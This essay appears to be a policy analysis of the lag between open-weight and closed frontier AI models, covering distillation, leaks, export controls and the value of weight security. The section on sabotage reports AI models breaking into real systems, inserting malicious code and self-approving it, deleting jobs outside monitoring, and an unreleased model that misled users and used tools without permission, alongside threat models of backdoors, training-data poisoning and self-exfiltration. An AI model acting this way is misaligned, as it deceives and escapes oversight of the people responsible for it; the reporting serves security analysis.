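Open-weight developers have far less computing power than the closed leaders, which is the main reason to suspect they get outside help. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

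A large saving doesn't have to come from a secret source, though. By the same estimates, GPT-4 took 3.6 times as many operations to train as K2.5, yet it scores 22 points lower. Methods and data improved for everybody during the almost three years between them, so a developer that trains later needs less computing power to reach the same level, even if it never sees the older model's outputs.

Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee efficiency either. When OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, it could draw on all its secrets and the outputs of its best models. The model scored 140.8. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had released a Qwen model that used almost the same amount of computing power and scored 145.8. This is a poor test of skill, because the error ranges overlap and OpenAI may not have wanted a free model to compete with the ones it sells. But it suggests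 that a high score for little computing power isn't in itself a sign of theft.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the computing power can make up for having less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho doubts that better methods can close the gap, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay more for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

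Copying is easier, and Ho gives examples of how quickly it can happen. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of a very rough estimate for o1. Much of the advantage may come from knowing that something is possible, because other developers then know where to put their effort.

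Copying still takes time. Ho points out that even a company that understood a new model on its release day would need to train its own, which might take three months. He also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. This is also some evidence against wholesale leaks, because a company with the complete recipe would presumably need fewer experiments.

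Ho concludes that the poorer companies probably can't fully make up a tenfold disadvantage. But to keep the lag to a few months, they only have to repeat, with fewer resources, what others have shown to work.

Release dates also make open models appear to catch up faster than they do. Nathan Lambert argues in *GLM-5.3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is likely the largest reason Chinese companies stay near the frontier. If a closed developer tests a model for three months before release and an open developer releases immediately, the measured lag is three months shorter than the lag between finished models, even if neither learned anything from the other.

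### How much distillation helps

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google published similar accusations around the same time. People mostly agree that some Chinese companies distil American models, but disagree about how much it helps them.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert discusses Anthropic's figures of about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He estimates that the other two together account for 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he wouldn't call it crucial.

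The leading open-weight models of 2026 on the tests described above came from Moonshot, which had a quarter as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax, and from Z.ai, which Anthropic didn't name. This suggests that Claude's outputs weren't the main source of progress, since MiniMax should otherwise have had the best models. The check is rough, because Anthropic can't count accounts it didn't detect, and all of these companies may have used other American models as well.

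The way developers now train reasoning models limits what distillation can do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its own successes and failures, so another model's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils, describes outside data as a way to start this process. This data makes the start cheaper but isn't essential. DeepSeek showed this when it developed R1 by also training a version that learned to reason without any such examples, though less efficiently.

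Ho calls distillation the most compelling of the explanations he considers. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on R1's outputs, the smaller model scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training process included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Ho guesses, with low confidence, from such cases that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it.

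Nobody seems to have measured how many months distillation takes off the lag. Lambert doubts that its effect can easily be expressed as a time gap, and War on the Rocks calls separating it from the other causes a complex exercise. The closest thing to an estimate is in a policy paper Anthropic published in May, which says that ending both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That figure is for the two measures combined, and Anthropic supports both.

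Ho's guess can be roughly converted into months of lag. Suppose that closed developers' training becomes ten times as effective each year, counting both larger training runs and better methods. A developer that must do without a threefold saving then falls behind by 12 × log 3 / log 10 months, or nearly six. If the saving is only twofold, the loss is about three and a half months. On these assumptions, losing access to closed models' outputs could double a lag of five months or so. A pace slower than the assumed tenfold would make the loss larger.

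The calculation also assumes that developers do not replace the lost data, which is unlikely to remain true for long. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions to hard problems, and Chinese companies could do the same at greater cost. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, based on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback. It expects the cut-off to hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, and to matter less to laboratories inside large firms such as Alibaba, which have other sources of data. Researchers at one laboratory had found Chinese data vendors too unreliable to be worth using. But the trade in American practice environments was growing by August, according to Lambert, so a replacement may already be emerging.

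Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation should be treated as a serious threat. They argue that its benefits compound, since a company with a better coding model can do its own research faster. But they concede that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than it fits independent innovation. But a steady lag could have other causes. Copying each new method independently takes a fairly constant time if it requires a few months of experiments and a three-month training run, and Ho thinks the lag has stayed similar because the ratio of computing power has. Over the longer run, the lag hasn't been especially steady. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models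 have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from four to 14.

Hacking is a better test. Kimi K3 scored poorly on exploits, which fits The Decoder's suggestion that it had learned from filtered outputs. But less than a month after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on exploits even though Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

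Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's whole gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training, which used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". If that is right, most of the gain came from the model's own practice. Lambert notes that a company can't simply distil practice environments or the systems for running them. No outsider has checked Z.ai's statement, and it doesn't rule out distillation, since further training can include other models' outputs. But it does make those outputs an unlikely main cause of the gain.

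### What is known about leaks

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the clearest account of the other ways to copy a closed developer's work. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms, data and hardware used to build it. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much.

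Toner describes three known thefts, none of which involved the weights of a leading model. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. Linwei Ding, an engineer convicted in January 2026, took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

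Better weight security might not have prevented any of these. A secret about training may fit into a sentence or two, as Toner notes, and researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. A developer could keep its weights on an isolated network and still lose its methods this way.

Stolen weights seem unlikely to explain today's lag. Open-weight developers who regularly obtained them should be able to match closed models much sooner than four to ten months after release. If they published a stolen model, its owner could inspect the file and might discover the theft. A thief might reduce that risk by using the stolen model only to generate training data, without the filters of a public service. Outsiders would have trouble telling this from ordinary distillation. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with a frontier model.

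If stolen weights contribute little to the progress of open models, better weight security would probably not lengthen the lag much. Weakening security could still shorten it, since thefts may be rare partly because current security stops most attempts.

### Who publishes, and who has stopped

The lag also depends on a handful of companies choosing to release the weights of models near the frontier. If they all stopped, the lag would grow by about a month every month, even if nobody's skill or security changed.

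| Developer | Leading model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July, and K3.1 Pro, November | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | Open after two weeks |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November | Closed, with smaller open versions promised |
| Amazon | Ergo, December | Open |

In April 2026, Meta's decision to offer Muse Spark only as a service left the best open model three months further behind the closed frontier. Meta made this decision although the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an essay in favour of open models in 2024. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in May, just below two closed models released on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights at launch on 8 April, the best open model would have been two months behind at release. Instead, the best open model that month was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was five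 months behind. Neither Meta's security nor Moonshot's methods caused the three-month difference.

Alibaba may be moving the same way. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports the closed release of its latest flagship, and Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's service. The change from earlier Qwen flagships is therefore less abrupt than Stan suggests. *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max outperforms both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding. If so, the best Chinese coding model does not have open weights.

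Companies also move from closed models to open ones. Baidu, for example, dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success. Ho attributes such reversals to business incentives, government strategy and the beliefs of chief executives, none of which are easy to forecast.

A developer can also publish a model with some of its abilities reduced. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Moonshot limited the offensive hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's general lag of two to three months may therefore say little about its lag on hacking. (Nor is the limit necessarily permanent, since people who download a model can train it further.)

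### Restrictions by governments

The Chinese government could do more to change the lag than any American security measure, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

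- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, which need not be overall ability.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and the largest training runs reached about a fifth of it. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. The ranking condition matters most for the lag, because any open model good enough to shorten the lag would probably rank in a top ten somewhere.

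The proposal may turn out to be mild. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reports that the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases. But the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only a duty to register exports beforehand took effect at once. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with Chinese state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October.

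The draft also includes a much stricter rule, an outright ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Depending on how officials apply it, the ban could limit open models' hacking ability without slowing their general progress.

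*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), written before the draft rules were proposed, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them. President Xi called for both in a July speech. The draft rules leave the balance unsettled, since officials could approve nearly every release or very few under the same text. ChinaTalk adds that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, so the lag might temporarily shrink.

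### Observations that would separate the explanations

A new American rule may show how much open models' progress depends on computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of advanced computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule could affect a leading open developer, since the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. It doesn't change who can use closed models or how well anyone guards weights. If Chinese open models fell further behind in 2027 after losing computing power, that would suggest their developers depend heavily on their own training. Help from closed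 models' outputs or from leaks would look more important if the developers lost computing power and still kept pace. China's export rules could also delay releases, which would make the effect of the American rule harder to isolate.

If a closed developer cut off outside access, researchers could measure the effect of distillation by comparing the companies that had relied on that access with those that hadn't. If distillation matters, Moonshot and MiniMax should slow down more than Alibaba. A capability that closed developers built but never offered to outsiders would be a cleaner test. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came close, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which is also strong at hacking, in the same month, so Z.ai could have learned from that model instead.

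Leaks are the hardest explanation to test. A confirmed theft followed by an unusually fast open release would be strong evidence, but developers and thieves both have reasons to keep a theft quiet. Another test would be to wait until one closed developer greatly improves its security while its rivals don't, then see whether open models start taking longer to match that developer but not the others. If the improvement protected only the weights, a longer delay would suggest that stolen weights, rather than leaked methods, had been helping open models keep up. With only a few frontier developers and a few major releases a year, it could take several years to distinguish such an effect from chance.

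## What a stolen model would add to a public one

Researchers measure the lag from the day a closed developer releases or announces a model. Developers finish the model some time before that, so a thief who copies it before outsiders see it could be ahead of the public for longer than the lag. But getting terabytes of weights out of a company and making them run also takes time, which shortens the thief's lead.

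### From the lag to the margin

Three quantities, all in months, are enough for a first estimate of the protected margin. R is the time from a model's completion to its release. L is the lag from that release until an open-weight model matches it. S is the time a thief needs to copy the weights and put them to use.

Suppose the thief starts on the day the developer completes the model. The thief can use it from month S, and everyone else can download an equally good model from month R + L. The margin, during which the thief has a better model than the public, is R + L − S months.

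| | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| R, completion to release | 0 | 3 |
| L, lag after release | 4 | 6 |
| S, time to steal and use | 1 | 1 |
| Margin in months | 3 | 8 |
| Advantage in task length on the first day of use | 1.7 times | 4 times |

The inputs are illustrative. Epoch AI puts the general lag at four months, and six months is the low end of the range for held-out tests, but R and S are guesses.

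In the last row, the length of task that open and closed models can do is assumed to double every four months. A lead of m months then multiplies that length by 2^(m/4), which is about 1.7 for three months and 4 for eight. The thief has the full advantage only at the start, because open models keep improving. An eight-month lead falls to a factor of 2 after four months of use and disappears after eight.

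A month of R changes the margin as much as a month of L or S, so the input that varies most matters most. Between these two cases, that is R. Raising only R in the first case, from zero to three months, doubles the margin to six months, while raising only L to six months gives a margin of five. Measured values of L vary more than this, from about two months to ten, but much of that variation comes from differences between tests, and someone who knows which skill the thief wants can narrow the range. The published figures do not include R.

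Holding a model back lengthens the margin only to the extent that open-weight developers need the release, either to train on the model's outputs or to learn what is possible. If they work out the methods for themselves, they match the closed model on the same day whether or not it is released, and each extra month of R shortens L by a month.

### How long developers hold models back

Developers rarely publish the day they finished a model, so outsiders have to infer R from test periods, leaks and remarks about internal use. The law may not help much either. Kwon and Casper (2026) find that some AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 cover only models that outsiders can use, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use.

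The blogger miclchen collected public information on how long outside evaluators had access to models before release in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before it launched the model in March 2023. That is a long interval, but developers often don't disclose how long tests last, so the known cases may not be typical. Evaluators can also see a different version from the one the public gets.

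On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing Mythos, after drafts of an announcement turned up in a publicly searchable data store. The first general release of a model of that class was Fable 5, on 9 June, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The internal model therefore preceded a public one of the same class by at least two and a half months. But selected organisations had Mythos Preview from 7 April, 12 days after Fortune's report, so R depends on what counts as a release. This problem affects more than one model, since GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several in the first five months of 2026 that went only to selected users.

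An unreleased general-purpose OpenAI model, built to work by itself for very long periods, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. About two months after announcing the result, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour it had seen during limited, monitored internal use of the model. If the model was still unreleased then, R was at least about two months.

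Anthropic also has stronger models in-house than the ones it sells. On 30 November 2026 it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company says the results came from "unreleased Claude models" and have no practical consequences for today's security systems. It had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, so the models must have existed for some time. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a researcher who saw the findings early, thought the result seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. Anthropic's statement doesn't compare these models with released ones, so the case is better evidence that the company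 has stronger internal models than of how far ahead they are.

Some models are never released. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). R is then undefined, and the margin is the time until some open-weight model is as good, minus S. Part of the work may still reach the public, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. A thief would have got a model that wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs alone. But the model also sometimes misled users about what it had done and used outside tools without asking, which would presumably have been a problem for the thief too.

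Anthropic's "Model 2" is the best-documented case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without meaning to sell them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives two measures of its lead. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Model 2 is 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether the model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, the difference is much larger:

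| Model | Score on the research test |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (unreleased) | 62.8% |

thezvi suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give it a full range of general skills. That is plausible, but the research test isn't precise either, since the newer Mythos 5 scores 4.5 points below its predecessor. A thief who took Model 2 instead of Mythos 5 would have gained perhaps a month in general ability and an unknown, probably larger, amount in AI research. The three months in the second example could therefore be too generous for most purposes.

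### Whether the published lag is a floor or a ceiling

In the original argument, a thief is ahead of the public for *at most* the length of the lag. That is true of a theft on or after the release date, because S and any time since the release are both subtracted from the lag. But if the theft happens at completion and R is longer than S, the thief's lead is longer than the lag. Developers have to guard their newest model from the day it exists, and a capable thief would presumably want that one. So for judging weight security, the published lag is closer to a lower bound on the thief's lead than to an upper bound.

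The 4.7-month lag isn't a strict upper or lower bound on a thief's margin. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview only on the day of the leak, R would be 12 days, and a thief who needed a month would have had a margin about three weeks shorter than the lag. If R were three months, the same thief's margin would have been nearly seven months.

A lag measured at release understates the margin, as the case of Gemini 3 Pro showed. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, which would make the margin larger still.

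Strong security can also work by lengthening S. Anthropic's ten listed controls for its weights include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. At ten megabits a second, for example, a 1.56-terabyte file would take more than 14 days to get out, and the thief would have to stay unnoticed the whole time. Delaying a thief matters relatively more when open models are close behind, because an extra month of S removes a third of a three-month margin but only an eighth of an eight-month one.

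### The hardware needed to run either model

The calculation treats a downloaded model as a full substitute for a stolen one of the same capability. One objection is that few people can run the best public models. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, the size used in the last example, and has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Spheron, which sells access to computing power, says the model needs at least 32 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that is widely available. Newer chips hold more, so fewer are needed. A user's post on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lists eight B300s or GB300s, 16 B200s, or eight of AMD's MI355X, and AMD also describes the MI355X set-up. Serving many users takes more chips, and Mozilla's configuration lists at least 64.

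Renting 32 H100s is expensive for a hobbyist but cheap for an organisation. GMI Cloud advertises H100s at $2.00 an hour, so 32 would cost $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week. In RAND's scale of attackers, a lone professional has a budget of $10,000, which would rent the chips for six and a half days. A crime syndicate has $1 million, which would rent them for about 21 months.

People with less hardware have to use weaker models. Tom's Hardware reports that on Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics card scores 23 points below. The server is presumably an older kind, since K3 fits on eight of the newest chips. The graphics card can be a data-centre part, since Tom's Hardware's example, Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines, needs 180 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI found in August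 2025 that the best models that fit on consumer cards trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer may be up to twelve months behind the frontier, rather than four.

The limit is less strict than these figures suggest, because K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs* proposes using this to run Kimi K3 on recycled servers with ordinary memory and some help from a graphics card. A rough calculation shows how slow this would be. The weights average 0.56 bytes per parameter, so the server has to read about 58 gigabytes for each token. Its two processors can together read at most about 410 gigabytes a second, which allows seven tokens a second, or perhaps somewhat more with the graphics card. At seven tokens a second, a million tokens would take around 40 hours. On GB300s, the software project vLLM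 measured 118 tokens a second for each user, and 370 with a technique that drafts several tokens at once. The recycled server would be adequate for someone who has a single question and can wait for the answer, but too slow for a long attack with many attempts.

A public model is easier than a stolen one for people with little hardware to use. Anyone who can't run K3 probably couldn't run a stolen frontier model either, but they can pay a hosting company by the token to use a public model. GMI Cloud counts nine companies that offer Kimi K2.6, with input tokens from $0.60 per million. For those who run the model themselves, AMD published instructions for K3 on the day it appeared. A thief has to write or adapt the software that runs the stolen weights, and loading them onto rented chips risks discovery.

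### States and criminals

For most criminals, then, a downloaded model is a fairly good substitute for a stolen one. They need ordinary hacking ability more than the hardest exploits, have limited hardware, and plan for the short term. The exceptions are groups that could sell the weights or demand a ransom for them. Such a group might not care how the stolen model compares with K3, as long as a buyer or the owner would pay for the weights.

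A state has its own data centres, can keep a theft secret, and may have targets that the best public model can't break into. It can also wait for an unreleased model. In the formula's terms, criminals will usually face the first case or something worse, and intelligence agencies the second.

Current security is strongest against the attackers who would gain less from a stolen model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its present protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, and it writes that no frontier developer can yet protect against them. If a stolen model's small advantage over a public one is a reason to relax security, it applies mainly to the protections developers already have. It is a much weaker reason not to build the protections that SL4 and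 SL5 require.

How attackers behave gives another hint about the premise. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, suspected state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals both misused Claude models. Open models were free to download by then, so at least some attackers preferred a closed service that could ban them. They may have wanted the better model or just the convenience. (Apart from one distillation case, the misuse didn't involve Fable or Mythos-class models, so it doesn't tell us what attackers would pay for the very best.)

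Someone can also use a closed model without having its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. A stolen key takes almost no time to use and needs no hardware, but it works only until the developer notices, whereas a thief can keep stolen weights permanently. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes the other routes with stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation.

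### Repeated theft and stolen methods

R + L − S is the margin for one theft, but an intruder who stays in the network can take the next model too. Suppose the developer finishes a better model every three months and the other inputs are those of the second case. The thief is eight months ahead of the public on the day they start using a stolen model. Three months later, when the lead has fallen to five months, the next stolen model is ready and brings it back to eight. The lead never falls below five months while the access lasts. Over two years, the thief is ahead for all 24 months, compared with eight months for a single theft.

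In the first case, the same intruder's lead is between zero and three months, because each model loses its advantage just as the next one arrives. The length of the margin therefore matters more when an intruder has long-lasting access, and finding the intruder after the first theft still protects a great deal.

A stolen research method remains useful after an open model catches up with a particular closed one, because the holder can apply it to every later model until competitors discover it or something better replaces it. By the earlier calculation, a method that halves the computing power needed is worth about three and a half months of progress, though mostly to states and companies, which can train large models. If one of those companies publishes the weights of a model trained with the method, the theft also shortens L, and therefore the margin, for every closed developer.

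### A stolen model as a research tool

Under the formula, the thief no longer has an advantage over the public once open models catch up with the stolen one. That may be wrong if the thief has used the stolen model for AI research in the meantime.

The gain from a stolen model depends on how much better it is at research than the best public model, which the thief could have used instead. Suppose the stolen model makes the thief's research 30% faster and the public one would have made it 20% faster. In eight months, the thief does 10.4 months of work instead of 9.6, and keeps that 0.8-month gain afterwards. If the stolen model doubles the speed and the public one would have made research 50% faster, the lasting gain is four months. Both figures are a little high, because public models would improve during the eight months.

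Nobody knows which of these is more realistic. Model 2's score on the research test suggests that unreleased models may be furthest ahead at this kind of work. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that in its February 2026 report, Anthropic had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how well its models could automate research, because the models had already reached the top scores on most of the tests. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment, for a similar reason.

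The weights would also make distillation more effective. Anthropic gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, and for Fable 5 it has a smaller model paraphrase much of what Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on its own transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much the base models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Someone with the weights could generate as much of the original text as their hardware allows, and the developer would have no account to ban.

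### Sudden jumps

The factors of 1.7 and 4 come from a smooth trend, but capability sometimes jumps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. At a doubling time of four months, the model's estimated seven-month lead over the trend in hacking equals a factor of about 3.4. A thief who copied Anthropic's best model shortly before the jump would have missed that gain.

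A jump in capability raises the value of a theft most if open developers can't repeat it quickly. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months, so Mythos Preview's jump didn't lengthen the closed lead much for that skill. But a developer that finds its new model is far better than expected has to decide on security before anyone can tell whether the advantage will last five months or fifteen. An average lag from periods of steadier progress isn't a good guide to that decision.

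### Sabotage and models that copy themselves out

Security also matters for reasons that have little to do with how long a thief would stay ahead of public models. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the risk of a model misusing far-reaching access inside an organisation. Its examples include a model that undermines safety research, hides backdoors in code, poisons its successors' training data, or copies itself out and operates independently.

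None of these has happened on a catastrophic scale, but models have done unauthorised things on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment. AISI deliberately gave models internet access and, according to ai.rud.is, ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. In the most serious, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. The testers had switched off the models' hacking safeguards in both cases, so the incidents don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

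Damage done by AI agents can be hard to trace. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes this was a mistake, but it has no record to check because the agents ran outside its monitoring.

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights stops both a dishonest employee and a model acting through one employee's account. But a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still let a model alter the training data for the next model.

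How much the lag matters depends on the threat. If a model copied itself out when equally capable models were already free to download, it would add less hacking ability to the world than a model far ahead of the public ones. It could still do harm that a downloaded model wouldn't, because it would be acting on its own aims and might know its developer's systems well. The lag doesn't matter for sabotage, because a poisoned training run damages the developer's next model just as badly even if a model as good as its last one is already public.

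## What a thin margin means for the number of leading developers and for racing

A lead of a few months is worth protecting only if somebody can do something useful with it. People who roughly agree about the length of the lag have reached very different conclusions about that:

- Strong weight security is poor value, since it keeps a few months for a few companies.
- A careful developer can spend the months on safety, unless a thief has taken them away.
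- Society can use the months to prepare for what the model can do.
- A protected lead concentrates power in whoever holds it, and drives others to race harder.

Which of these is right depends partly on who is close behind the leader, and that is usually another closed developer.

### How crowded the lead is

Epoch AI found that the top position among AI models changed hands about every seven weeks. On the ECI, for instance, OpenAI lost the record to Google on 18 November 2025 and regained it 23 days later. At the seven-week average, the top position changes hands two to four times in the four to seven months open-weight models take to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes similar gaps. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their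 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

The lag also determines how many companies have a lead to protect. Suppose each closed developer were seven weeks behind the one ahead of it. (The real spacing is uneven, and Epoch AI's figure doesn't measure it.) If open-weight models were seven months behind the first developer, they would trail five closed developers, compared with three if the lag were four months.

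A company that falls behind the open models also has trouble selling its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that even a short period of exclusive use can cover the cost of developing an idea. The lag gives closed developers such a period. NDTV reports that after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena benchmark, said investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses increasingly chose free models. If the lag shrank a great deal, there might be many companies near the frontier but very few that could afford to advance it.

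### Whether a few months repay the cost

The premises of the case against strong security are easier to find in print than its conclusion. In NDTV's report, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured says that the gap is collapsing exponentially and will soon be gone. He based this on a trend in AISI's hacking figures that hasn't clearly continued since. In a 2025 essay on nonproliferation and adaptation, Helen Toner argued more carefully that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so keeping it in a few hands gets harder and would need ever more intrusive controls. Her argument weighs against relying on security for long, but she didn't conclude that a delay is worthless.

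A hypothetical example shows when the sceptics would be right. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind, and a thief copies a closed model at release and publishes it a month later. The theft makes that level of capability public four months early. If better security lowers the chance of such a theft from 20% to 5% a year, it prevents an average loss of 0.6 months a year (0.15 × 4). If the same security slows the developer's research by 5%, the developer also loses 0.6 months a year (0.05 × 12).

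But a month of one company's research isn't worth the same as a month in which nobody outside that company can use a dangerous model. The developer also pays the whole cost of security but gets only part of the benefit, since most of the people it protects aren't its customers. So a company could reasonably decide that strong security isn't worth the money, even though the benefit to everyone else could exceed the cost.

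### Months to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that when AI starts to speed up AI research, a developer with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right. He contrasted a lead of one or two years with a lead of one or two months. The measured lags of open-weight models fall between the two, and a typical lead over the next closed developer is close to the shorter one.

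Anthropic has since done something like this, giving up part of its lead to protect the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes voluntary steps that include delaying the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal.

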